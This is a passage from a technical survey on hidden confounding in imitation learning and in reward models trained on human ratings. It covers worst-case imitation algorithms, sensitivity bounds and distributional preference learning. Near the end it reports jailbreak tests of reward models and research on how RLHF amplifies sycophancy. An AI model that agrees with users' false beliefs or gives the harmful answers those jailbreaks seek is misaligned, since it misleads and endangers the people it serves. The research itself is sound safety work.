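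Work on larger problems still tends to assume that hidden context doesn't last from step to step, or to rely on extra information. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each step its own hidden variable, which affects the action, the reward and the next state. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, use recorded proxies for the hidden context. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) describes practical policy learning over unlimited horizons as a significant challenge when the recorded process isn't Markovian, as is usual when hidden context lasts. As recently as October 2026, *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* stated that evaluating policies from confounded records requires additional causal assumptions or auxiliary variables.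 No general method yet gives useful bounds for long episodes with lasting hidden context.

### Which assumption fits human demonstrators?

People's private knowledge usually lasts from one decision to the next. A doctor who notices that a patient is frail will remember it at the next decision, and a carer knows throughout a session which of a patient's arms is stiff. Bruns-Smith says it is unreasonable in many applications, especially medical ones, to assume that the hidden context is drawn afresh at each decision, and the same is true of most demonstrations. The assumption suits brief events such as a horn or a gust of wind, if each event is unrelated to the next and the record captures its consequences. An analyst should assume that anything the demonstrator knew about the patient, the customer or the purpose of the task lasts, unless there is good evidence otherwise.

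The one-decision assumption can be realistic if a fixed protocol governs everything after an initial judgement. It can also be a fair approximation if the record soon contains what only the person knew at first, for example when a blood test confirms what the doctor suspected. It is less convincing for a driver, who makes every decision with the same private knowledge. Asking demonstrators which decisions they made by rule and which by judgement would help to show whether the assumption holds.

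If hidden context affects many decisions, it makes more sense to limit its influence on the whole episode than on each decision. A Rosenbaum Γ of 2 at each of ten decisions allows hidden context to change the odds of "always act" against "never act" by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. Few experts who accept a factor of 2 for one decision would accept 1,024 for a whole course of treatment. If they think the total factor is at most 4, and the influence is equal at every decision, the limit for each decision is about 1.15. In the coin example, always acting would then appear to succeed 67% of the time instead of 97% (own arithmetic).

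## Training an imitator against the worst case

Learning the robust policies of the last two sections requires recorded outcomes, which demonstrations usually lack. Ruan and colleagues apply the worst-case idea to imitation. Their learner has records of the expert's states and actions and a family of candidate reward functions, one of which correctly gives the expert's average reward for each action in each state. The records may fail the π-backdoor test. They seek a policy that does at least as well as the expert in every world that fits the records.

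Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The hidden context may influence the expert's action, the reward and the next state, but it changes randomly at every step, as in Bruns-Smith and Zhou's method.

### How badly could each action turn out?

Let P(a | s) be the share of visits to state s in which the expert took action a. For those visits, r̂(s, a) is the average reward and T̂(s′ | s, a) is the share that led to state s′. In the remaining visits, action a might have earned anything from 0 to 1 and led anywhere, so Manski's assumption-free bounds give, at every step,

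P(a | s) r̂(s, a) ≤ r(s, a) ≤ P(a | s) r̂(s, a) + 1 − P(a | s),

P(a | s) T̂(s′ | s, a) ≤ T(s′ | s, a) ≤ P(a | s) T̂(s′ | s, a) + 1 − P(a | s),

where r and T are the reward and the transition probability if someone took action a on every visit.

To find the worst transitions, Ruan and colleagues give every next state its lowest permitted probability and assign the rest to the state with the lowest value. Suppose the expert took an action half the time, 90% of those visits led to a state worth 0.8, and the others led to a state worth 0.2. The recorded average is 0.74. In the worst case, the better state gets a probability of 45% and the average drops to 0.47 (own arithmetic). The remaining probability can go to a state that never followed the action in the records, so in a hospital the worst case could be that a routine treatment would have killed every patient who didn't get it.

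### When both rewards and transitions are confounded

Ruan and colleagues prove that if every combination of state, action, reward and next state has a nonzero probability, no policy without the hidden context can be guaranteed to match the expert. The same records could have come from a world in which every such policy does worse than the expert from every starting state.

The proof constructs that world by letting each action earn a reward only in the visits where the expert chose it. In all other visits, the action earns nothing and leads to the worst state. In the earlier example with success rates of 80% and 60%, the expert succeeds 70% of the time. In the constructed world, action 1 would succeed in 40% of all cases and action 0 in 30%, so no policy could exceed 40%. Over several steps, the imitator also reaches every good state less often than the expert did.

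Imitation may still succeed in the actual world, where the expert may have hardly used the hidden context. But to get a guarantee, the analyst must rule out some possible worlds. Ruan and colleagues do this by assuming that hidden context affects either the rewards or the transitions, but not both.

### When only the rewards are confounded

If hidden context doesn't affect the transitions, the learner can estimate them from the records and work out how often any policy would visit each state. Let d_E(s) and d_π(s) be those frequencies for the expert and the imitator, with later visits counting for less. The worst-case shortfall is then

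gap(π) = max over r̂ of Σ P(a | s) r̂(s, a) [d_E(s) − π(a | s) d_π(s)],

where the sum runs over states and actions and the maximum over the candidate reward functions. If some policy has a gap of zero or less, it does at least as well as the expert.

The algorithm for this case, CAIL-R, adapts GAIL. In GAIL, the imitator's reward for each step is −log(1 − D(s, a)), where D(s, a) is the second network's estimate of the probability that the step is the expert's. CAIL-R multiplies this reward by P(a | s).

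The weight is there because P(a | s) is the share of cases in which the records show how the action turned out. Like the pessimist's rule for single decisions, the weight favours actions the expert took often, since a rare action could have failed in every case where the expert did not take it.

This differs from copying the expert's frequencies. If two actions have the same recorded success rate and the expert takes one 90% of the time, always taking that action guarantees 90% of the rate. A clone, which copies the expert's 90/10 split, guarantees 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of it (own arithmetic).

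### Can the gap reach zero?

In a one-step problem, the imitator cannot influence which states it meets, so d_π equals d_E and the gap becomes

max over r̂ of Σ P(s) P(a | s) r̂(s, a) [1 − π(a | s)].

No term is negative, and the sum is zero only if the policy always takes every action that ever earned the expert a reward. This is impossible once two actions have earned rewards in the same state. Ruan and colleagues use the same one-step calculation to illustrate their impossibility theorem, but they don't mention that it also rules out their guarantee for CAIL-R in one-step problems.

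With more steps, the imitator can make up for this loss by reaching good states more often. If only one action in one state earns a reward, the imitator must take that action there at least as often as the expert visited the state, whatever action the expert took.

An example in the paper's appendix, with two states and two actions, meets the condition. Nearly all the reward comes from taking action 1 in state 0. The expert does this in 62% of visits to state 0 and earns about 0.50 per visit. Always taking action 1 there guarantees the same 0.50, because at worst it fails whenever the expert chose action 0, and the expert earned almost nothing in those visits. In state 1, action 0 leads back to state 0 68% of the time and action 1 does so 51% of the time, yet the expert uses both. An imitator that always takes action 0 in state 1 spends 57% of its time in state 0, compared with the expert's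 53%. In the long run, it earns at least 0.284 per step, compared with the expert's 0.264 (my calculation, which assumes the reward function is known).

The guarantee therefore has content, but enlarging the family of rewards can break it. If the family also includes a reward of 1 for every action in every state, the expert would receive 1 per step under that reward, while the policy just described secures only 0.53. No policy can close this gap unless it only takes actions that the expert took every time (own argument). The network in CAIL-R is flexible enough to represent such a reward, so training it until it stops improving doesn't establish the guarantee. Establishing it requires writing down a narrow set of plausible rewards and computing the gap for them.

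The expert must also have made avoidable mistakes, like choosing action 1 in state 1. An expert who makes the best possible use of both the state and the hidden context does at least as well as any policy that sees only the state. The gap then can't fall below zero, and it can reach zero only if the hidden context was useless (own argument). The better the expert, the less likely it is that this method can guarantee matching them.

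### When only the transitions are confounded

Here the recorded rewards are correct for each state and action, but the imitator doesn't know where its actions lead. The second algorithm, CAIL-T, calculates how often the current policy would visit each state under the worst permitted transitions. It then trains the second network on those visits, improves the policy, and repeats. The corresponding theorem again guarantees expert performance if the worst-case gap is zero or less.

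In this case, copying the expert's frequencies gives a gap of zero in one-step problems, because transitions don't matter. Longer problems are difficult because, in the worst case, the imitator reaches every state except the worst one less often than the expert did, for the same reason as in the impossibility theorem. It can compensate only by getting more reward from its actions in the states it does reach.

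If the reward depends only on the state, actions earn no reward of their own that could compensate, and the gap is positive whenever states differ in value and any action may lead to any state (own argument, following the steps of the impossibility proof). Survival is such a reward. A policy that avoided a costly and needless treatment might pass the test, since the saving comes from the action itself, but a policy judged only by how many patients live could not.

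### The three experiments

Ruan and colleagues published their experiments in 2024. The baselines were behaviour cloning and ordinary GAIL, neither of which allows for hidden context.

The first experiment tested the impossibility theorem on 1,000 random problems with two states, two actions and rewards of 0 or 1. The expert saw the hidden context, which affected both rewards and transitions, and the imitators saw only the state. Every imitator did worse than the expert.

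This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Ruan and colleagues list the full probabilities for only one problem, and they report that their method fell short of the expert by 1.902 there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expert's return is 4.06 and the highest return any policy can secure in the worst-case world is 2.16, a difference of 1.90 (own arithmetic). They therefore seem to have scored the imitators in worst-case worlds, where the theorem rules out success. The experiment agrees with the algebra but doesn't measure how often imitators fail in ordinary worlds. Their method still did better than cloning and GAIL on that problem.

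In the second experiment, a simulated car learned when to speed up and slow down. The policy's inputs were the car's own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. The demonstrator also knew about conditions, such as a slippery road, that affected the reward, which combined safety, comfort and efficiency. No set of recorded inputs passed the π-backdoor test. Over 100 test drives, CAIL-R consistently earned more reward than GAIL or cloning. CAIL-R and GAIL had the same inputs and differed mainly in the weight P(a | s), so the result shows that the weight can help in practice. But Ruan and colleagues tested only one kind of confounding, and they report returns without the computed gap, so it is unclear whether the guarantee applied.

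The third experiment used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. The state described the patient's health, such as whether a fast heart rate had persisted, and the action was to treat or not. The reward represented the doctor's aims, such as keeping the patient alive. The hidden context represented facts that the database masks or omits, such as the patient's socio-economic status or the carers' experience. CAIL-T performed best, while cloning and GAIL did not match the expert.

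That result comes from a simulation, not from treating patients, so it depends on how well the simulation represents the effects of treatment, which can't be determined from confounded records. The example also doesn't fit the method's assumption that the hidden context changes from one step to the next, because a patient's socio-economic status stays the same.

Later work has not tested these algorithms on larger problems. Tagor and colleagues describe earlier causal imitation methods, including these, as suitable only for short tasks with few variables, and they did not test CAIL-R or CAIL-T in their robot mazes. One obstacle is that robot actions are continuous. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) point out in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* that any exact value of a continuous action has probability zero, so P(a | s) is undefined as a weight.

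Juliani and colleagues use the same kind of bounds, but to guide a robot's training. They use confounded records to estimate the highest value each state could have, then give the robot extra reward for moving towards states with high estimates. This extra reward doesn't change which policy is best, so a loose bound slows learning without making the final policy wrong. Their robots learned better than robots trained without the extra reward, or with extra rewards that ignored confounding. But the robots had to practise and collect real rewards, which an imitator working from old records cannot do.

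*Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) lets the same hidden confounder affect several actions in a row. Past states may then no longer be valid instruments, so its method first searches for ones that are. In three simulated control tasks, it learned better policies than the baseline. Like Shao and colleagues' method, it replaces worst-case bounds with assumptions strong enough to recover a single policy. Even under such assumptions, Shao and colleagues' bound on the shortfall from the expert grows with the square of the episode's length and includes a term for whatever the history doesn't reveal about the hidden context.

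### Limiting how much the expert used the hidden context

Ruan and colleagues' bounds allow for an expert whose every choice depended on the hidden context. Most experts rely on it less. Bruns-Smith and Zhou note that bounds that set no limit on hidden influence are generally much more conservative than a sensitivity analysis.

Tan's model provides such a limit, and combining it with CAIL-R takes only a small change (own derivation). Under that model, the true average reward of an action is a weighted average of its recorded rewards, and each weight is at least P + (1 − P)/Γ, where P is short for P(a | s). If no reward is negative, it follows that

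r(s, a) ≥ W(a | s) r̂(s, a), where W(a | s) = P(a | s) + (1 − P(a | s))/Γ.

The gap then becomes

max over r̂ of Σ r̂(s, a) [P(a | s) d_E(s) − W(a | s) π(a | s) d_π(s)],

and the training signal for each step is −W(a | s) log(1 − D(s, a)). At Γ = 1 the weight is 1 for every action, which gives ordinary GAIL. As Γ grows without limit, the weight approaches P(a | s), which gives CAIL-R. For an action that the expert took 10% of the time, the weight is 0.55 at Γ = 2, 0.28 at Γ = 5 and 0.1 with no limit.

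A similar change works for CAIL-T. Each transition probability must lie between W times and P + Γ(1 − P) times its recorded value, and the probabilities must still add up to 1. These are the constraints in Bruns-Smith's worst-case backup. In the example with states worth 0.8 and 0.2, the worst-case average is 0.71 at Γ = 2, compared with 0.47 when there is no limit (own arithmetic). A finite Γ also rules out transitions that never occur in the records. The worst case therefore includes no deaths from a treatment if the records contain none, which is reassuring only if the records are extensive.

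A guarantee is now possible even in a single step. In the 80% and 60% example, where the expert succeeds 70% of the time, always taking action 1 is guaranteed to succeed at least 70% of the time if Γ is no more than 1.33 (my arithmetic). Hess and colleagues' sharp bound, which also requires the weights to average 1, extends this guarantee to Γ = 2.

The sharp bound depends on how rewards are distributed, and demonstrations seldom record rewards. When every reward is a success or a failure, the average reward determines the distribution. Otherwise, someone with only demonstrations can use the simpler weight W, which needs just the expert's action frequencies and a family of non-negative rewards.

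Tennenholtz and colleagues also use a Γ in imitation, but theirs limits how far the odds of each context may differ between the expert's records and deployment. A value of 1 means that the mix of contexts is unchanged, though the expert may still have relied on the context completely. Their learner sees the context when it acts, so the two Γ values are not interchangeable.

### Skilled experts need a large Γ

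A limit on hidden influence that is too low gives a false sense of security, and it can easily be too low when the demonstrator is skilled. As a constructed example, suppose that one of two actions is right in each case, each is right equally often, and nothing in the recorded context indicates which. The expert sees the hidden context and picks the right action 95% of the time. The log then contains equal numbers of both actions, and each succeeded in 95% of the cases where the expert chose it. A policy without the hidden context is right half the time, whichever actions it chooses.

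When action 1 is right, the odds that the expert takes it are 0.95/0.05 = 19. On average the odds are 1, so the correct Γ is 19. The table shows the success rate that an analyst would think "always take action 1" is guaranteed to reach (own derivation).

| Γ assumed | Lower bound from the weight W | Sharp lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 71.3% | 92.5% |
| 5 | 57% | 85% |
| 10 | 52.3% | 72.5% |
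| 19 | 50% | 50% |
| No limit | 47.5% | 47.5% |

At Γ = 19 both bounds equal the true rate. At Γ = 5 the sharp bound gives a floor of 85%, which is 35 points too high. The 5% of cases that failed can have a weight of at most 3, so the analyst concludes that at most 15% of all cases would fail. The weight W gives a floor of 57%, which is also too high but much closer, because it leaves out some of the information that the sharp bound uses. A sharp bound can still be wrong when Γ is too small, and its error is larger here because it uses the wrong assumption in full.

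The analyst could not detect the problem from the log. The log would look the same if both actions succeeded 95% of the time for everyone and the expert chose between them by tossing a coin. In that case, any policy would succeed 95% of the time.

When two actions are equally frequent and the expert picks the right one with probability q, the correct Γ is q/(1 − q). That is 4 for an expert who is right 80% of the time, 9 for 90% and 99 for 99%. Keeping only the best demonstrators' records to improve the data therefore raises the Γ needed if those demonstrators succeed because of the hidden context, but not if they succeed by making better use of what is on record.

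No finite Γ is valid for an expert who is always right. In the hidden-coin game that Ruan and colleagues begin with, the expert is always right, so the log contains no failures. With no failures to reweight, the sharp bound puts the success rate of either action at 100% for every finite Γ, when the truth is 50%. Only the version without a limit gives the true rate. Each action has a weight of 0.5 and a recorded success rate of 100%, so the floor is 50%, and Ruan and colleagues' worst case is what actually happens in this game.

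## Bounding errors in a reward model learned from ratings

Ratings record how good people judged the options to be, which demonstrations usually don't. Hidden context can still distort a reward model trained on ratings. If a computer assigns prompts and answers to raters at random, the model averages over what the raters knew, but may take the wrong kind of average. The model may also average over the wrong people if raters judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves.

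### Two ways to get the average wrong

A chatbot that can't see the hidden context has to treat everyone who sends the same prompt alike. Let r(x, y, u) be the value of answer y to prompt x for someone with hidden context u. The chatbot does best if it picks the answer with the highest average value among the people who will send that prompt. For each pair of answers, a reward model should therefore learn the score difference

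D = Σ P(u | x) [r(x, y, u) − r(x, y′, u)],

where P(u | x) is the mix of contexts among future users who send prompt x.

The reward model's scores instead depend on p, the recorded share of verdicts in favour of y. If a Bradley–Terry model fits the verdicts perfectly, y's score minus the other answer's score is log(p / (1 − p)).

The first error can occur even if the raters are a perfect sample of future users. Suppose that 60% of the raters favour y by 3 points and 40% favour y′ by 10 (own example). The first group picks y 95% of the time and the second almost never does, so y wins 57% of comparisons. The model in effect averages these votes and gives y the higher score. But D averages values, and by that measure y′ is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 points.

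The second error comes from asking the wrong mix of people. Suppose that medical experts prefer a technical answer 80% of the time, patients prefer it 20% of the time, and experts made 90% of the recorded comparisons (own example). The technical answer wins 74% of comparisons, which gives a score difference of 1.05. If 90% of the people who ask after launch are patients, the right difference is −1.11. Votes from the right mix would have given −1.05, so averaging votes instead of score differences adds little error here, because the two groups feel equally strongly.

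Letting people write their own prompts doesn't bias the score for a given prompt if the same kinds of people send it later. Bias arises if the mix of users changes, or if the model applies what it learned from one group's prompts to another group's. Hidden context may also affect which answers people see and whether they rate them.

### Reward models count wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which average a reward model takes. In a set of n answers, the Borda count of answer a is its average chance of winning a comparison:

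BC(a) = (1/n) Σ P(a preferred to b), summed over the answers b.

They prove that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry model ranks the answers by their Borda counts. This is because training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted wins match its recorded wins. All the answers are compared with the same alternatives, so an answer that wins more often must get a higher score.

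A comparison between two responses doesn't record how strongly the rater prefers one to the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college and is trained on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Responses that mention the grant therefore lose most comparisons, and the chatbot learns to leave it out, although a minority of students badly need the information.

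The ranking is correct if hidden context makes people's views vary in the same way for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order then matches the order of average values, under mild conditions on the variation. The ranking can be wrong when some answers divide people more than others.

No algorithm can remove the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that when raters always pick the answer they value more, even unlimited comparisons don't determine which answer has the higher average value. If raters are noisy, the strength of their preferences does affect how often each answer wins, but only slightly. In the 60/40 example, suppose the minority favoured y′ by 4 points instead of 10. Then y would have the higher average value, by 0.2 points, but its share of wins would rise only from 57.2% to 57.9% (own arithmetic).

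Average value is also a debatable target. It requires comparing how much different people care, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to cater to those with the most extreme preferences. The first error matters less to a developer who targets majority opinion instead, but the second still matters because a majority opinion is no use if it comes from the wrong people.

### What distributional preference learning can detect

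Siththaranjan and colleagues' proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the scores for answer a form a bell curve with mean μ(a) and standard deviation s(a), and the model predicts that a beats b with probability

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A divisive answer gets a wide curve, because its comparisons are closer to even than its mean would suggest. Another version spreads probability over a fixed list of possible scores.

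The share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between the means gives a measure of hidden context:

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[s(a)²]).

In their 2023 experiments on the HH-RLHF comparisons, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone. It fell to 0.53 when they combined the two without telling the model which was which. The list version showed the same pattern.

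They then tested whether the ranges could make a reward model safer. Each test prompt was a jailbreak, a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each came with a safe answer and a harmful one. The cautious models scored each answer by the lowest 1% of its range.

| Reward model | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness ratings only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
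| Standard, harmlessness ratings only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curves, both, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores, both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring answers cautiously. When Siththaranjan and colleagues instead used the average of the range, both versions did worse than the standard model on jailbreaks, at 30.5% and 32.1%.

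Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, point out that the method keeps a separate range for each item and loses track of which group gave which score. Suppose, using my own numbers, that one group values A and B at 1 and C at 0, while the other values A and B at 0 and C at 1. All three items get the same range, but A followed by B satisfies only the first group, while B followed by C gives each group something. They accept that this doesn't matter when a chatbot's answer is a single choice, but it does for a robot or an agent that makes many choices.

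A more serious limit for anyone worried about confounding is that the method detects only disagreement between ratings. If every technical question in the data came from an expert, the ratings on those questions would agree, and the model's ranges would be narrow (own argument). A high r² is therefore not evidence that the ratings suit other users.

### When ratings can be trusted for new users

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out what would have to be true for a reward model to predict verdicts it has never seen. They adapt three standard assumptions from causal inference:

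- The recorded verdict is the one the rater would give whenever they faced that prompt and pair of answers.
- Once the recorded information is taken into account, the prompts and pairs people rated are unrelated to the verdicts they would have given.
- Every relevant kind of prompt and pair had some chance of appearing.

The middle assumption rules out hidden confounding. The last assumption can't hold literally for text, since almost every answer is new. It has to hold for the underlying qualities of answers, such as truthfulness and length, which often go together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar illustrate the difficulty with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which an AI model scored answers for several qualities, including truthfulness and instruction-following. These scores are correlated, so a reward model can't easily separate the quality that caused a preference from one that accompanied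 it. More data of the same kind would not help much, because the informative cases are those in which the qualities conflict.

In their HH-RLHF test, each objective always appeared with its own type of prompt. This completely violated the middle assumption, and accuracy on mismatched combinations fell almost to chance. Real data will usually violate the assumption only partly, so it would be useful to know how wrong the scores can get when the hidden influence is limited.

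### Limiting the hidden influence on a verdict

A limit on the odds of a verdict gives a simple bound (own derivation). Suppose that each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula once we know the hidden context. The log-odds that someone with context u prefers y are then

L(u) = r(x, y, u) − r(x, y′, u).

Now assume that no context moves the odds away from the recorded odds by more than a factor of Λ:

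|L(u) − log(p / (1 − p))| ≤ log Λ for every u.

The right score difference, D, is a weighted average of the values L(u). An average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so

|D − log(p / (1 − p))| ≤ log Λ.

The bound doesn't depend on the weights, so it covers both errors at once. It holds regardless of how people came to rate their prompts and regardless of the mix of future users, as long as those users' contexts stay within the same limit. It also holds if Λ limits how far two raters can differ, because the recorded odds always lie between those of the most and least favourable raters.

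The table converts D back into a percentage, the share of the time that a rater with exactly that score difference would pick y.

| Recorded preference for y | Λ = 1.5 | Λ = 2 | Λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 to 69% | 43 to 75% | 27 to 86% |
| 70% | 61 to 78% | 54 to 82% | 37 to 90% |
| 80% | 73 to 86% | 67 to 89% | 50 to 94% |
| 90% | 86 to 93% | 82 to 95% | 69 to 97% |

At Λ = 2, a 70% preference keeps its direction, but a 60% preference may not. A preference can reverse once Λ exceeds its recorded odds, p / (1 − p), which are 1.5 for a 60% preference and 9 for a 90% one.

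Λ and Γ limit different arrows in the causal diagram. Γ limits the effect of hidden context on what a person chose. Λ limits its effect on the verdict and leaves free how strongly it affects which prompts and answers people rate. (Some papers use the letters differently. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), Λ is the limit on treatment odds in Tan's model, called Γ here.)

The two earlier examples show how large Λ can be. Patients preferred the technical answer with odds of 1 to 4, while the recorded odds were 2.8 to 1, so Λ is 11.4. In the 60/40 example, the minority's strong feelings raise Λ to about 29,000 (own arithmetic). The bound is correct in both cases but doesn't show which answer is better. It is useful only where hidden context shifts verdicts slightly, as when a rater knows that a minor detail is wrong. If different users want opposite things, the developer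 needs to find out who they are.

### Random assignment removes most of the error

If a computer assigns comparisons at random to a fair sample of future users, the contexts behind D are the same as those behind the recorded verdicts. The bound is then much tighter, because only the error from averaging votes remains.

For the 70% preference at Λ = 2, individual raters may prefer y between 54% and 82% of the time, but their average must be 70%. The largest error occurs if 57% of them are at the top of that range and 43% at the bottom. Their average log-odds are then 0.94, while the model learns 0.85. Without random assignment, D could be anywhere from 0.15 to 1.54 (own derivation).

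The difference in tipping points is even larger. A 60% preference may point the wrong way once Λ reaches 1.5 without random assignment, but with random assignment this can't happen until Λ reaches about 83. At that point, 72% of raters could favour y with odds of 4.7 to 1 while the other 28% favour y′ with odds of 55 to 1, which makes the two answers equally good on average (own derivation).

For two answers and moderate differences between raters, Borda aggregation seems from these numbers to matter far less than who rated what, though it has been widely discussed as a flaw in reward models. That conclusion depends on raters being noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. If raters always pick the answer they value more, however slightly, their votes don't show how strongly they feel, no finite Λ applies, and averaging votes can reverse any ranking.

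### Pairs that nobody compared

So far, p has been the recorded preference for the pair in question. But a reward model mostly scores answers that nobody has compared, by generalising from similar answers that people have compared.

If the reward model infers the difference between A and C from comparisons of each with B, the two errors add up, so at Λ = 2 the odds can be off by a factor of 4 instead of 2. Hidden context also makes the inference less reliable. Suppose that half of the raters score A, B and C at 6, 3 and 0, and the other half have no preference (own example). A beats B in 73% of comparisons, and B beats C in 73%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these results predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time, but the true figure is 75%.

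*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives a condition under which scores can reproduce all the comparisons. The comparison probabilities must be those that would arise if, for each prompt, preferred and rejected answers came independently from two separate distributions. Comparisons from a mixture of raters with different contexts will generally not satisfy this condition.

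Near-unanimous ratings add a further problem, because a small hidden influence on a lopsided comparison can greatly change the predicted preference for a pair that nobody rated. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) compares two models that both assign a preference of 2% in one comparison, but assign 99.99% and 98.01% in another. Chaining the two comparisons gives a preference of 99.5% in the first model and 50.1% in the second (own arithmetic).

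### Training a policy multiplies the error

Developers usually train the chatbot to maximise its average score minus a penalty for moving away from its starting policy, π_ref. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. The ideal result has a simple form:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y) / β),

where r̂ is the learned score. Dividing by a small β magnifies every score difference, including the errors. If a score difference is off by log Λ, the policy's odds between the two answers are off by a factor of Λ^(1/β). With Λ = 2 and β = 0.1, that is 2^10, or 1,024.

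A 60% preference then multiplies the policy's odds of choosing y over y′ by 58. In the worst case at Λ = 2, correct scores would instead have multiplied its odds of choosing y′ over y by 18. A 70% preference still favors the right response at Λ = 2, but the correct factor could be anywhere from about 5 to about 5 million (own arithmetic). Keeping the odds within a factor of 10 of their correct value at β = 0.1 requires Λ to be no more than 1.26.

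Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a closely related calculation, proposing that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. If a fifth of the verdicts come from such raters, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the comforting answer, an even preference becomes 53% in favor of that answer, and the answer's score rises by 0.12. At β = 0.1, this increase multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by 3.3 (this report's arithmetic).

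More raters would not correct the shift. In another of their examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 under shared conditions and provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The loss of information makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size. These numbers are illustrative. The evidence that annotators work under strain comes mostly from content moderation, and nobody has yet measured how strain affects preference ratings.

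Whether a scoring error changes a chatbot's behaviour also depends on how the chatbot behaved before training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They prove that, for a given prompt, training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the answers that show it have a higher average of exp(r̂ / β) than the rest. A few sycophantic answers with very high scores can therefore make sycophancy more common, even if sycophantic answers score worse on average. The change is small if the chatbot was almost never sycophantic before training. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

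Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This limits the harm that errors in the scores can do. Suppose that 1% of the starting policy's answers share a flaw, and that the reward model scores them log 2 higher than the others when it should score them the same. Training with β = 0.1 would raise their share to 91%. Picking the best of 16 answers can't raise it above 15%, however wrong the scores are, because 85% of the time none of the 16 is flawed (own arithmetic). Developers who doubt their ratings but have to use them could start with this method.

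### When training is still guaranteed to help

An error of 1,024 in the odds is large, but a developer may only need to know that the trained policy is better than the starting one, which is easier to establish.

For a given prompt, suppose that every learned score difference is within log Λ of the correct one. Let V be the share of probability that training moved from some answers to others. Then

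true average gain ≥ learned average gain − V · log Λ (own derivation).

Errors in the learned reward matter only where the policy has moved probability, and they are at most log Λ per unit of probability moved. For example, suppose a policy starts by choosing y and y′ equally often and learns to always choose y, which moves half of the probability. With a 70% preference for y, the learned gain is 0.42 and the deduction for possible error at Λ = 2 is 0.35, so the policy is guaranteed to have improved by at least 0.08. With a 60% preference, the learned gain is 0.20, which is less than the deduction, so improvement is no longer guaranteed.

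β doesn't appear in this formula. A small β pushes the policy further, but V can never exceed 1, so the deduction is never more than log Λ. For long answers, V will often be close to 1, since the trained policy rarely produces the same wording as the starting one. A developer can then use a rougher rule, that the average score must rise by more than log Λ, which is 0.69 at Λ = 2 and 2.3 at Λ = 10. The scores must be on the original Bradley–Terry scale for this to work, because rescaling them changes the gain but not the error limit.

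The guarantee covers only hidden context. A reward model may also be wrong about answers unlike any in its training data, and training a model against it tends to produce such answers. In synthetic experiments by Gao and colleagues, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite, the learned reward kept rising after the score from a larger reference model had begun to fall. A large gain in learned reward is therefore reassuring only if fresh ratings confirm it.

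The bound is too wide to use if both tests fail, meaning that most of the preferences that matter have recorded odds below Λ and the average gain is smaller than the deduction. At Λ = 2, odds below Λ correspond to preferences weaker than 67%.

### What recent methods assume

The recent methods described here do not allow for hidden confounding of the kind that Λ limits, although they are said to produce reward models or policies that are "robust", "unbiased" or free of spurious correlations.

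Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate how often raters would prefer a new policy's answers to the starting policy's. Their estimate combines a model of the raters' preferences with a model of how the answers were generated, and converges on the right value if either model is correct. They tested it on artificial film-review ratings with a true preference rate of 68.1%. The error shrank as the data grew if at least one model was correct, but barely shrank after 800 records if both were wrong.

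This protects against a badly fitted model, but not against missing information. Xu and colleagues assume that both answers come from the starting policy given only the prompt, so hidden context can't affect which pair a rater sees. That is reasonable if the developer generated the answers. But they still estimate the preference of the recorded raters. In the example with experts and patients, the method would converge on the experts' view of the technical answer.

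Because ratings are expensive, other methods learn from what users do, such as copying an answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat a copy as evidence that the user liked the answer and was inclined to act. A missing copy could mean that the user disliked the answer or wasn't inclined to act, so their method estimates how likely each explanation is. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of safety ratings, the resulting reward model explained 79% of the variation in true preferences, compared with 55% for a model that treated every missing copy as dislike.

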